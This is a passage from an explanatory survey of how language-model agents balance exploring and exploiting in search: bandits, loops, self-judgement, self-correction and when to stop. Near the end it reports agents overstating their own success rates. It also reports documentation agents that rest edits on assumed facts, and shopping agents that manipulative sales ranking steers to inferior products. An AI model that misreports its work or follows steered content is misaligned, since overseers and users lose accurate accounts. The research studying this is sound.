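Suppose the chance of success grows with the square root of the budget. If a full run succeeds 30% of the time, a half-length run succeeds 21% of the time, and at least one of two half-length runs succeeds 38% of the time. If a full run succeeds 90% of the time, at least one of two half-length runs succeeds only 87% of the time. Splitting the budget helps a searcher that usually fails and slightly harms one that usually succeeds. Qwen3-4B fits this pattern, since it scored 0.91 on the tree with a single run of 48 queries and no split raised that score.

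### Handing the search to a "new" agent

The second remedy keeps one run but periodically deletes the conversation and replaces it with a summary. The model reads in the summary that it is taking over from a previous agent that was terminated. For the curve, the summary lists all the points in order and the largest gaps between them. For the tree, it lists the values found, the best node and the frontier.

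With 48 queries, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 0.33 to as much as 0.62 on the curve, from 0.71 to 0.82 in the tree, and from 0.45 to 0.66 on the conditions. The best number of summaries differed between tasks. JafariRaviz and colleagues did not test any other model this way.

The summary adds advice but no new facts about the problem. In the tree, it includes a warning not to "blindly continue the last path" and a suggestion to try a different part of the frontier. The gain could therefore come from the tidier record, the shorter context, the change of role or the instruction to switch. Giving the model the same advice without deleting the conversation would have separated some of these effects.

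### Earlier and later bandit experiments

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues had already found that language models commit early to one option in bandit tasks, in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024). In their harder version, one button gave a reward 60% of the time and each of the other four did so 40% of the time. The model received only the results of the buttons it pressed.

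A greedy player tries each button once and then always presses the one with the highest average. If the best button fails on its first trial and any other button succeeds, the player never returns to the best button, because its average stays at zero while the other's stays above zero. This happens in about 35% of games. GPT-4 did worse with the plainest prompt, never pressing the best button again after the early rounds in over 60% of runs.

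The researchers tried up to 32 prompt designs with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The only combination that worked reliably was GPT-4 with a prompt that hinted at the need to explore, asked for step-by-step reasoning, and replaced the raw history with the number of presses and average payoff for each button. With that prompt, in 40 runs of 200 rounds each, GPT-4 rarely abandoned the best button and earned about as much as Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm.

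The summary seems to have been essential, because the same prompt with the raw history failed. With the summary, the model didn't have to count trials and could see directly which buttons had few. Krishnamurthy and colleagues warn that summarizing is harder in complex settings, where the model may try each option only a few times. Most search trees have this problem, because a typical branch is visited only once and an average then gives little information.

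Some prompts caused the opposite failure, in which the model pressed all the buttons about equally often and never settled on the better one. Two of the three GPT-4 configurations that avoided early commitment failed this way, so making a model switch more often does not ensure that it will settle on the better one.

*Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) tested exploration and exploitation separately. Reasoning models were the most promising at exploitation, but were often too slow or expensive to use. Tools and summaries helped other models on tasks of medium difficulty, yet all the models still did worse than a simple linear regression. Models were more useful for exploration when there were many possible actions with meaningful descriptions, because they could suggest good candidates. This favours having the model propose branches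 while a program keeps track of their results.

Models also committed early when the options were other agents. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), a model delegated each of 50 successive tasks to one of two peers, one better than the other. Over 30 runs, most models gave nearly all the tasks in a run to a single peer. They settled on that peer within a few rounds, and it was often the worse one, while a standard bandit rule kept testing both before it settled.

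Rewarding a model for completing tasks may make it explore less. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) let agents roam through text environments without a task and measured the share of important places, objects and states they discovered. Reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks lowered Qwen3-4B's share from 28.5% to 18.8%. The agents had no goal in this test, so the result may not hold when a model explores in order to reach one.

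### Judging each move from the outside

Park and colleagues score every move in a search, whereas the bandit and trap experiments mainly measure where it ends up. Their agent walks through a partly hidden grid in which some cells contain tasks, and some tasks can be done only after others. The agent sees only its own cell and the directions it can go. It must complete a goal task within a step limit. The tasks have random four-character names, so the agent can't guess where they are from general knowledge.

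At each step, a program works out which destinations would be productive. A task is "ready" if the agent knows its location and has completed the task's prerequisites.

| Situation | Productive destinations | A wasted move counts as |
|---|---|---|
| No task is ready | Unvisited cells | Exploration error |
| The goal is ready | The goal | Exploitation error |
| Other tasks are ready and no unvisited cells remain | Ready tasks | Exploitation error |
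| Other tasks are ready and unvisited cells remain | Both | Both errors |

A move is wasted if it brings the agent no closer to any productive destination. This test alone isn't enough, because an agent between two destinations could walk back and forth forever and always be approaching one of them. The program therefore also keeps a "stale score" for the moves since the agent last entered a new cell or completed a task:

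S = c + e + n

Here c counts the independent loops in the agent's route, e adds 1 for each crossing of the same connection after the second, and n adds 1 for each visit to the same cell after the second. When there are several destinations, a move that raises S is an error even if it brings the agent closer to one of them. Suppose an agent in familiar territory steps from a junction into one passage, returns, steps into another and returns again. The last move takes it to the junction for the third time, which raises n by 1, so the program flags the move.

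On a logarithmic scale, the exploration error rate accounted for 95% of the variation in success rates across 13 models, while the exploitation error rate accounted for less than 1%. Part of this follows from the task, since an agent can't complete a goal it never finds and every wasted move counts toward the step limit. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded every time, but in the second half of a run, Claude mostly headed for known tasks while Gemini continued to visit new cells.

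Adding one sentence to the prompt telling GPT-4.1 to prioritise exploration raised its success rate from 63% to 80%, while a sentence telling it to prioritise exploitation lowered it to 50%. Giving it a running summary of visited cells, unvisited neighbours and ready tasks helped more, raising success from 63.0% to 92.6% (from 17 to 25 of 27 runs). The same summary raised Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's success rate from 51.9% to 88.9%.

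Everything in that summary was already in the conversation, so the models had failed to use information they had. Okcu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their grid worlds, where the model often represented the situation and the value of its options more reliably than it acted on them. A map can also reduce revisits in newer models. In *MNIST-PRO* (2026), agents move across a partly hidden canvas of handwritten digits. Replacing a text record with a grid map cut Gemini 3.6 Flash's revisit rate from 16.3% to 6.1% on the easier level. On the harder level, GPT-5.6-Terra's revisit rate was still 46.1% with a map.

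Park and colleagues' metric does not score the decision to switch between exploring and doing tasks. When tasks are ready and unvisited cells remain, the agent may pursue either, and no purposeful move counts as an error. An agent that walks away from a ready task one step before reaching it makes no error if it is heading for a new cell. This is fair to agents with different strategies, but it means a low error rate doesn't show that an agent switches at the right time.

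### Abandoning promising lines of thought

A reasoning model can make the opposite error, leaving a path too soon, when it searches within its own text. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this "underthinking" in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, a study of early open reasoning models, mainly QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, on hard mathematics and science questions. A "thought" here is a stretch of reasoning that follows one approach, and a switch to another often begins with a word such as "alternatively". On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, wrong answers contained far more switches than correct ones and were more than three times as long.

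That pattern alone doesn't show that the models switched too soon. A model that doesn't understand a problem will also try many approaches, and it's right to leave each one. To separate the two cases, the researchers asked two other reasoning models whether each thought could lead to the correct answer if continued. They then calculated an underthinking score over the wrong answers:

score = average of (1 − tokens up to the end of the first correct thought / total tokens)

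If an answer contains no correct thought, its score is 0. In one example, QwQ had a workable idea within its first 411 tokens, then wrote another 7,270 tokens across 24 more thoughts and guessed. That answer's score is 1 − 411/7,681, or about 0.95.

Wang and colleagues report that over 70% of wrong answers contained at least one correct thought. This figure is probably too high, because in a test on 90 examples the judges wrongly approved about 18% of the incorrect thoughts. If such errors were independent, an answer with ten incorrect thoughts would have an 87% chance of containing at least one that the judges called correct. Errors on the same problem are unlikely to be independent, so the real distortion may be smaller, but long answers still have more chances to be counted by mistake. The judges also saw the correct answer, which the model didn't have when it decided to switch.

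In a more direct test, the researchers discouraged switches by lowering the raw score, or logit, of switching words by 3, but only during the first 600 tokens of each thought. This divides the odds of such a word by about 20, so a word with a 20% chance of coming next drops to about 1%.

| Model and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Switching words before | Switching words after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
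| QwQ, AIME 2024 | 38.3% | 44.1% | 16.1 | 13.9 |
| QwQ, graduate science questions | 57.6% | 59.1% | 21.1 | 7.3 |
| QwQ, hardest MATH500 problems | 83.1% | 83.7% | 12.6 | 5.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 61.4% | 64.1% | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8% | 74.8% | 13.8 | 5.7 |

Accuracy rose in all five comparisons, which is reasonable evidence that these models sometimes left good approaches too early. But most of the gains are small, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. The largest gain came with the smallest reduction in switching words, so the timing of switches may matter more than their number, or some of the gain may be noise.

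A prompt telling DeepSeek-R1 to complete every idea hardly reduced its switching between ideas, and accuracy fell from 73.8% to 72.4%. The prompt also asked for concise solutions, so the test didn't isolate the effect of telling the model to finish each idea.

*SmartSwitch* (2025) likewise found more underthinking on harder problems and in wrong answers, using a thought-length threshold of 100 tokens. It also stresses that switching is useful when a thought proves unworkable. A thought's length is a poor guide to whether it is unworkable. In Countdown, a model can work out in far fewer than 100 tokens that 52 and 33 won't make 50, and it is then right to switch. A penalty on switching words has the same weakness, because it discourages the model from leaving dead ends as much as from leaving good ideas.

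*SteadyThought* (2026) tries to be more selective by training the model at the points where it switches thoughts. The training examples favour continuing a promising thought over leaving it, and the method is meant to leave the model able to change course elsewhere.

These studies don't establish a general tendency in either direction. The underthinking results come from models from 2024 and early 2025 writing out solutions to exam questions, where trying a new approach only uses more tokens. In the trap tasks, the model gets a result after each query, often slightly better than the last, and has an obvious next step along the same path. A correction that helps in one setting could therefore hurt performance in the other.

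### Telling the two errors apart in a log

A log shows how long a model stayed on each path, but the right length depends on what the alternatives offered. Some simple statistics help when someone knows the best option. Krishnamurthy and colleagues measure early commitment by the share of runs in which the model never chooses the best option in the second half of the run. They measure failure to settle by the share of rounds in which the model chooses its least-used option. If that share is close to an equal split, the model has learned little from its results.

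*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* measures the share of rounds in which the agent picks the option with the highest average so far, which can be calculated without knowing which option is actually best. The measure is most informative early in a run, because later a good agent that has found the best option and a greedy one that has missed it will both score close to 100%.

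*Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) divides the missing reward into a part due to exploration and a part due to exploitation. Suppose the best possible reward is 45, the best the agent could obtain from what it discovered is 33, and it actually obtains 25. Exploration then accounts for 12 of the missing points and exploitation for 8. This helps show whether an agent overlooked a solution it had already found. But it doesn't separate the two switching errors, because an agent that stays on a trap chain and one that leaves a good chain halfway both fail to discover the reward of 45.

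Replaying the model's decisions would help distinguish leaving a path too soon from staying on it too long. At each point where the model left a path, a program could restore the state, make the model continue for a while and let it finish with its remaining budget. If continuing succeeds more often than leaving over several replays, the model left too soon. Where the model stayed, the program could force a switch instead. If switching succeeds more often than staying over several replays, the model stayed too long.

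In the tree with 36 queries, a model that has used ten on a trap chain will finish with a score of 0.33 if it stays there. If it moves to another gateway at random and follows one chain, it will average about 0.71, because three of the other five gateways are good and 26 queries are enough to finish a good chain. Staying therefore lowers its expected score by about 0.37. After 30 queries, staying lowers it much less, because the remaining six are too few to finish a good chain. The log therefore has to include the remaining budget as well as the state and the frontier.

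When a model reasons in writing, the text before it switches paths is its state, so a program can easily restart from there. The same model should write the continuation without seeing the correct answer, and the comparison should include runs in which the model may switch freely. If a program can't restore an agent's earlier state, only the weaker statistics are available.

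## Loops and judgements that rest on themselves

People use "circular" for two faults in a self-judged search. One is repetition, in which the model repeats an action or argument and learns nothing new. The other is a judgement supported only by the model's own earlier output, such as a high score for a step the model already favoured when proposing it. A program can often find repetition in a log, but the second fault leaves no such trace, because a search can rest every decision on one mistake without ever repeating a step.

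### Asking a model whether it is stuck

The prompt in *DORA Explorer* makes loops an explicit reason to explore. Before each action in a text game, the model answers GREEDY or EXPLORE. It should answer GREEDY if it knows its goal and how to reach it and is confident about the next action. It should answer EXPLORE "only if you are stuck in an observation-action loop" or uncertain. After GREEDY, the model simply writes its most likely action. After EXPLORE, there are four more steps:

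1. The model picks a number λ, which ranged from 0 to 10 in the experiments.
2. The model lists 20 possible actions.
3. The program discards every action that the agent has already taken at the same observation, meaning the text the game is currently showing.
4. The program scores the remaining actions and draws one at random, with odds proportional to e^(λ × score).

The score is higher for actions whose tokens are likely on average under the model, and lower for those with a few very unlikely tokens. If two actions score 0.8 and 0.4, the higher-scoring one is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen at λ = 2.5, the median choice of λ, and 55 times as likely at λ = 10.

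In TextWorld, a set of cooking quests, Llama-3.1 8B chose to explore at 4% of steps, Mistral 22B at 17%, Llama-3.1 70B at 21% and Qwen-2.5 7B at 42%.

The researchers counted a loop whenever the agent repeated an action at the same observation, and an escape when it then reached a new state within three steps. These are the counts for Llama-3.1 8B, with loops first and escapes second:

| Method | TextWorld | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld |
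|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 612 / 3 | 2,551 / 9 | 811 / 0 |
| Prompt that advises new actions when stuck in a loop | 663 / 5 | 2,321 / 10 | 721 / 1 |
| Written thought before each action | 656 / 14 | 2,466 / 13 | 801 / 4 |
| DORA | 185 / 36 | 1,234 / 45 | 111 / 12 |

In the second row, advice alone did almost nothing. DORA's reduction in loops is large, but the escape rates exaggerate the contrast. TextWorld has ten tasks of at most 100 steps, so the total of 612 loops must count every repeat within a long cycle separately. The escape rate therefore depends heavily on how long the cycles last. An agent that repeats itself 50 times before escaping records 50 loops and at most a few escapes, while one that repeats itself once and moves on records one of each.

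Fewer loops also didn't lead to much more success. Llama-3.1 8B's average score in TextWorld rose from 40.7% to 50.2%, with a standard error of 6.9 points on the second figure. In ALFWorld, where loops fell by 86%, its score rose from zero to 2.8%, or one success in 36 attempts.

### The model's answer and the program's filter

The third step makes these results hard to credit to the model's judgement. Once the model answers EXPLORE, the program removes the actions that would repeat an earlier choice, so the agent can't loop at that step as long as one new action remains on the list. An EXPLORE answer chosen at random would give the same protection.

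Because the filter stops an exploring step from repeating an action at the same observation, the 185 remaining loops in TextWorld must come from steps where the model answered GREEDY. If the counts cover one run per task, the model explored at only about 40 steps. A first repeat doesn't mean that an agent is stuck, but the model evidently answered GREEDY during many repeats that the prompt was meant to catch. The exploring steps may still have prevented hundreds of loops, because leaving a cycle once also avoids the repeats that would have followed.

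The ablations show that the scoring matters. One version kept the model's decisions, the candidate lists and the filter, but chose randomly from the remaining actions, with equal odds. With Qwen-2.5 7B, it scored 15.3% in TextWorld, compared with 45.4% for DORA and 29.2% for the plain prompt. Avoiding exact repeats is not enough, because an agent can take a new but useless action every time.

Another ablation replaced the model's choices with a fixed schedule that explored most at the start. Scores in TextWorld fell from 42–70% to 6–21% across three models, in a single run each. This suggests that a fixed schedule works poorly in these games, but it doesn't show that the model recognises loops, because a rule that responds to the situation might do as well. None of the ablations removed the filter, reported loop counts, or compared the model's choices with those of a program that explores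 whenever the agent is about to repeat an action. *DORA Explorer* names explicit loop detection as future work.

### Why models repeat themselves

Reasoning models also loop within their own text. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. They tested open models on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. When the models always chose the most likely next token, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen looped in 76% of responses and a 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, while QwQ-32B, whose outputs it had learned from, looped in only 4%. A student that had learned perfectly wouldn't loop more than its teacher, so the researchers see imperfect learning as a main cause.

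They trained small models on an artificial task to show how this could happen. A walker starts next to a junction with five paths, only one of which leads to the goal. In the training examples, the walker moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returns to the start with probability 0.3. Returning is easy to learn because the destination is always the same. The right path is hard to identify, and a model that can't tell the five apart spreads the 0.7 evenly among them, giving 0.14 to each. Returning is then the single most likely action, and a model that always takes the most likely action will go back every time. In general, if returning has probability p and the model can't distinguish n paths, it gets stuck when

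p > (1 − p) / n

With p = 0.3, three paths are enough. In the experiment with five paths, the trained model reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases, while picking a path at random would reach it in 20%.

In search terms, returning to the start counts as a switch. A log of this model would show constant switching even though the model explored almost nothing, so a high switch rate can be a symptom of a loop.

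A second experiment removed the difficulty by making all five paths equally likely in the training examples. The trained model was still slightly more likely to take some paths than others, and these tended to be the same paths each time it returned to the junction. On average it took its most-used path almost 12 times, and it reached the goal in 44% of cases. Training on examples that favoured untried paths eliminated the repeats, and the model nearly always reached the goal.

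More randomness helps, but it doesn't correct what the model failed to learn. In a version of the first task where the examples included some wrong paths, responses sampled at temperature 1 averaged 67 steps, while a perfect learner would need 25. Pipis and colleagues acknowledge that real reasoning is far messier than this task. In one of their examples from real models, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating a fact about a word problem, while QwQ-32B made substantial progress continuing from the same text.

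Some tasks cause loops much more often than others. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) presents 700 problems designed to cause them, including long division, path planning and logical paradoxes. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62% of these problems but on only 7% of those from AIME 2025. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with reasoning switched on, looped on about 5% of the designed problems, nearly always by repeating digits. Loops of repeated statements were common mainly in open reasoning models.

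Duan and colleagues report no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. But in Duan and colleagues' own figures, the looping rate falls from 62% to 50% between the 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions of the distilled Qwen models, while it stays near 30% for three sizes of Qwen3. Size may matter only in some model families.

### Detecting a repeat

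A program needs only a list of visited states to detect exact repeats. It writes each state in a standard form, checks whether that form is already on the list, and adds it if not. In Countdown, it can sort the remaining numbers so that "52, 2" and "2, 52" count as the same state. This catches many duplicates. Of the 288 possible two-step sequences from four numbers, a third combine two separate pairs, and each of these reaches the same state as the sequence that does the same two operations in the other order.

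These duplicates occur between branches, since a single Countdown path never returns to an earlier state. The warning about "circular operations" in Herr and colleagues' prompt therefore can't refer to a true cycle. It might refer to getting an earlier number back, but that can be correct. With 8, 5 and 5 and a target of 8, the steps 8 + 5 = 13 and 13 − 5 = 8 look circular but solve the puzzle, because they use up the two spare fives.

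Agents in text games can return to an earlier state, and whether a filter detects this correctly depends on what it compares. DORA's filter compares observations, which don't always identify the state. ALFWorld often returns "Nothing happens" after a failed action, so a filter that relies on this text alone may treat two different rooms as the same place and discard an action that failed in one but would work in the other. If the text includes a clock or step counter, the filter makes the opposite error and treats every state as new. Some repeats are useful, such as checking again whether a long calculation has finished.

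Exact comparison misses a repeated idea when the wording changes. An agent may search for "year the first factory opened" and then for "date of first plant opening", and get the same pages both times. Comparing the results would catch this case, but reasoning has no results to compare. Pipis and colleagues describe a model that made an error in a divisibility problem, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same error several times. A program that looks for repeated text would detect this loop only if the model also repeated its wording.

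Duan and colleagues looked for such repetition in the model's internal activations. They used these to represent each sentence, then sorted the sentences of each looping response into 200 clusters. The reasoning was cycling through the same few clusters in different words before the text began to repeat word for word. Failed attempts to start afresh, such as "maybe I can try", often came just before the loop. They use this shift in activations as an early warning. The method needs access to the model's internals, which outside developers don't have for most commercial models, and similar activations don't prove that a sentence adds nothing.

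### When one error supports every judgement

A search can avoid all of these loops and still be circular in the second sense. When one model proposes a step, scores it highly and then decides to continue, the three judgements can share the same errors and so provide little more evidence for the step than one would.

Suppose a model proposes 1,000 good steps and 1,000 bad ones, then judges each step up to three times, first when it scores the step, then when it decides whether to continue, and last in a final review. Each judgement approves all the good steps and 200 of the bad ones. The table shows how many bad steps have passed every judgement so far.

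| Judgements | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 40 | 153 | 200 |
| 3 | 8 | 150 | 200 |

If the model's errors are independent, 99% of the steps that pass all three judgements are good. If its errors are fully shared, the figure is 83%, the same as after one judgement. In the middle column, the model wrongly passes the same 150 bad steps every time, and its other errors are independent. The figure is then 87%, and further judgements don't raise it.

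An external check can catch more of the remaining bad steps than a second judgement by the model, even if it is less accurate, provided its errors are independent of the model's. Such a check, wrongly approving 30% of bad steps, would cut the 200 that passed the first judgement to 60. A second judgement by the model leaves 153 in the middle case, even though the model's error rate is only 20%.

Self-judgement can still help. In this example, the first judgement raises the share of good steps from 50% to 83%. But it is a mistake to count later agreement as fresh evidence without knowing how much the judgements' errors overlap.

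### How much the errors overlap

Results on models judging their own output are mixed. In Mendes and Ritter's WebShop experiment, GPT-4o's performance did not visibly suffer when it judged its own proposals, but on one of Chen and colleagues' test sets, CodeLlama was no better than chance at judging its own database queries.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) measured how often a model agrees with itself. The researchers had ten models produce something with a stated property and then judge whether it had that property. For example, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" is correct, then answers its own question. The researchers compared the agreement rates with how often each model repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed.

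Models that gave more consistent answers also repeated more of the known mistakes, even after allowing for their scores on a medical exam. This is a correlation across only ten models, so it doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes. Within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict whether the model was prone to mistakes about it. The second result matters more for a search, because the controller relies on one model and has to separate its reliable judgements from its unreliable ones.

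Clearing the conversation before asking a model to review its own work doesn't seem to make the review independent. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 items written by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). On a measure that combines errors found with false alarms, the same model's reviews scored 27.1% in the original conversation and 28.6% in a fresh one, which wasn't a significant difference. A second review in the original conversation scored 21.7%.

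Replacing one Claude reviewer with GPT-5.4 made a bigger difference. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 64 of the 150 errors between them, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found nearly as many as the mixed pair (76 of 145 errors, compared with 82), so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. The data are also weak, because Song excluded one set of same-model reviews after an audit raised doubts about where its text came from, and could not check the remaining same-model records against raw output.

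Even a different model is only partly independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make many of the same errors, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. Song reports that on one leaderboard in that study, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models that grade work against a list of criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The two kinds of judge could share a bias, but disagreement among the human raters who set the correct grades could also explain part of the overlap.

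### Asking a model to correct itself

Self-correction tests whether a model can find its own errors without outside help. Some of the gains reported in early work depended on an answer key. With a key, a program can have the model revise only its wrong answers, so revision never spoils a right one. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models frequently failed to improve on reasoning tasks without this kind of feedback.

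Later results depend more on the task. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models answer a question and then revise the answer with no new information. One task was SAT, in which the model must set variables to true or false so that a logical formula holds. The others included multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The table gives percentages of all questions for two of the models:

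| Task | Model | Right at first | Right after revision | Wrong turned right | Right turned wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 93.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 |
| SAT | DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 92.7 | 14.5 | 0.4 |
| BBEH | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0 | 34.5 | 12.8 | 13.3 |
| BBEH | DeepSeek V3.1 | 39.0 | 42.8 | 7.0 | 3.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0 | 13.5 | 11.0 | 8.5 |
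| Humanity's Last Exam | DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.5 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 8.5 |

On SAT, the models corrected many wrong answers and changed almost no right ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek abandoned 63% of its right answers and Claude 77%, yet DeepSeek's score still rose by 6.5 points. A model that could detect its errors would keep far more of its right answers, so part of the gain may come from getting a second try. Comparing revision with two independent attempts at each question would have tested this, but Stav and colleagues didn't do so.

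The last column is closest to the switch decision, because abandoning a right answer resembles leaving a good path. Asking a model to reconsider can itself cause such changes. In Codenames, a game about giving one-word clues, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. A controller that asks "should I explore?" after every step gives the model many opportunities to leave a good path.

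Better models may not correct a larger share of their errors. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found that GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its mistakes on school mathematics problems, while the much more accurate DeepSeek corrected 16.7%. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. But DeepSeek, with 94% accuracy on 500 problems, made only about 30 errors and corrected about five, so the difference could easily be chance. All three models in the study were worse at correcting an error when told where it was, which is a more useful finding for search.

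*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports gains from correction methods both with and without external sources, but the gains were more stable when the model could consult such sources.

### Checking can be easier than solving

The usual defence of self-judgement is that a model may recognise a solution it could not easily have found. The SAT results support this. Finding settings that satisfy a long formula can take a very long search, but checking a proposed setting takes one pass through the formula. Stav and colleagues also found larger gains on the BBEH subtasks whose answers two other language models rated as easier to verify.

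Where checking is that easy, though, a few lines of code can usually do it without error and with very little compute, as with a SAT answer or a Countdown sum. The tasks where self-checking looks best therefore often have little need for it. The defence matters more for tasks where a model can check an answer but a program can't, such as judging whether a document supports a claim.

The idea that checking is easier than solving also applies much more to finished answers than to decisions inside a search. In the state with 27, 33 and 13 and a target of 50, two calculations would confirm a solution if there were one. To know that there is none, the model must rule out as many as 48 sequences of operations or find an argument that covers them all. After the first step of a seven-number puzzle, confirming a solution takes five calculations, while ruling one out can mean excluding over 2.7 million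 sequences. A model that answers "explore" because the current path "cannot reach the target" is claiming that no solution exists from that state, and checking that claim is about as hard as solving the puzzle from there.

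## Deciding that the search is finished

In Countdown, a model can verify its final sum. It has no such check when it gathers evidence for a question, shops for the best laptop or updates a manual. It has to decide for itself when it has done enough, and it can stop too early or too late.

### How overconfidence ends a search early

Suppose a model's answer is 60% likely to be right, and a right answer is worth 1. Another round of search would fix 30% of wrong answers, leave right ones unchanged, and carry a penalty of 0.05. The true gain is 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12, which is more than the penalty, so the search should continue. If the model estimates a 95% chance that its answer is right, the estimated gain is only 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015, so it stops.

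With these figures, another round is worth its cost until the answer is about 83% likely to be right. Starting from 60%, that takes three rounds, which raise the chance to 72%, 80% and 86%. The overconfident model misses their entire gain, which is about 0.11 after costs. A model that estimated 80% would also be overconfident, but it would still search again. Overconfidence ends a search early only when it pushes the estimate above the break-even point, which depends on the cost of a round.

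Agents can be even more overconfident than this. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents inspected finished work on 100 hard programming tasks and estimated the chance that it had succeeded. GPT's estimates averaged 73% when the true success rate was 35%, Gemini's 77% against 22%, and Claude's 61% against 27%. An estimate of 73% wouldn't end the search in the example above, because the estimated gain from another round would still be 0.08. With a penalty of 0.10 per round, the model would stop, although the true gain at 35% would be nearly 0.20. Estimates also clustered near the top of the scale for both successes and failures, so a cut-off on confidence would hardly separate them.

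The bias toward overestimating success is present before a task begins. *Blind Spots* (2026) compared models' predicted and actual success rates on command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set of tasks, the models lowered their predictions, but by less than their success rates fell.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that such scores can rank cases but don't work as probabilities until someone recalibrates them. If answers with a stated confidence of 95% were right 60% of the time in past runs, a program can use 60% in the calculation instead, and the search in the example continues.

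### Answers given before the evidence

An overconfident agent is likely to stop searching too early, but measuring early stopping requires a record of what the agent had found when it answered. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents SeekBench, which labels the evidence at every step of a search. A result counts as good evidence if it is clear and contains enough information to answer the query. An answer is premature if the agent gave it without ever finding good evidence.

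After comparing several models with human experts, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini label 28,493 runs on seven sets of questions. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, with and without worked examples in the prompt, and four search agents trained by reinforcement learning:

| Agent | Answered without good evidence | Found good evidence but gave no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.1% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with examples | 51.1% | 2.4% |
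| DeepResearcher | 46.1% | 4.8% |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 4.7% |
| ASearcher | 34.3% | 4.4% |
| Search-R1 | 22.6% | 18.7% |

The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% of the time when they had none. More searching might not have closed that gap, because questions with evidence that is easy to find may be easier in other ways. Shao and colleagues also removed questions that agents could answer without searching, which leaves out cases where answering early is sensible.

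The labels also have a weakness, because the labelling prompt rates each result against the query that produced it rather than the original question. An agent that has found only one of two necessary facts can count as having good evidence, so the table probably understates how often agents answer multi-part questions too early.

Agents also stop searching too early when they update documentation. In *DOGBENCH*, Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a code change or a reported gap and had them update a product's documentation. The researchers audited 1,267 of the resulting edits. In 30.1%, the agent had changed the first plausible page and left other affected pages out of date. In 33.1%, it had missed decisive evidence and relied on plausible assumptions instead. The agents could search the whole repository, so these failures were not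 due to a lack of access.

### When someone else orders the results

Stopping at the first acceptable option is often reasonable. Suppose a shop lists 2,112 products in random order, 24 to a page. The best product is on the first page in only one search out of 88. But on a single measure such as price, the best of the first 24 will rank about 85th overall on average, or roughly in the top 4%. A buyer in a hurry might accept that. The calculation no longer holds if the seller decides which 24 products come first.

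*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested shopping agents in simulated online marketplaces where exactly one product is best for each request. Each task has a neutral version and a steered version, with the same catalogue and prices. The steered version uses eight common sales techniques, including sponsored placement, biased ranking and prices that leave out necessary extras, to favour a random set of products that never includes the best one. Across five model families, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of neutral runs and 17.3% of steered ones.

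The hardest tasks have 2,112 products on 88 pages. GPT-5.6-Sol with high reasoning bought the best product in 90% of neutral runs. In all 50 steered runs, it stopped on page 1 and bought a product that met the stated requirements but wasn't the best. The neutral runs show that the model can do the task, but not that it searches more deeply in a neutral shop, because the best product may be easier to reach there. The 50 steered runs also cover only five tasks, in a shop designed as a stress test.

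The order of results affects what an agent buys as well as what it finds. In another test, Li and colleagues moved one inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top. Before the move, agents visited it in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. Afterward, they visited it in all 60 and bought it in 48.

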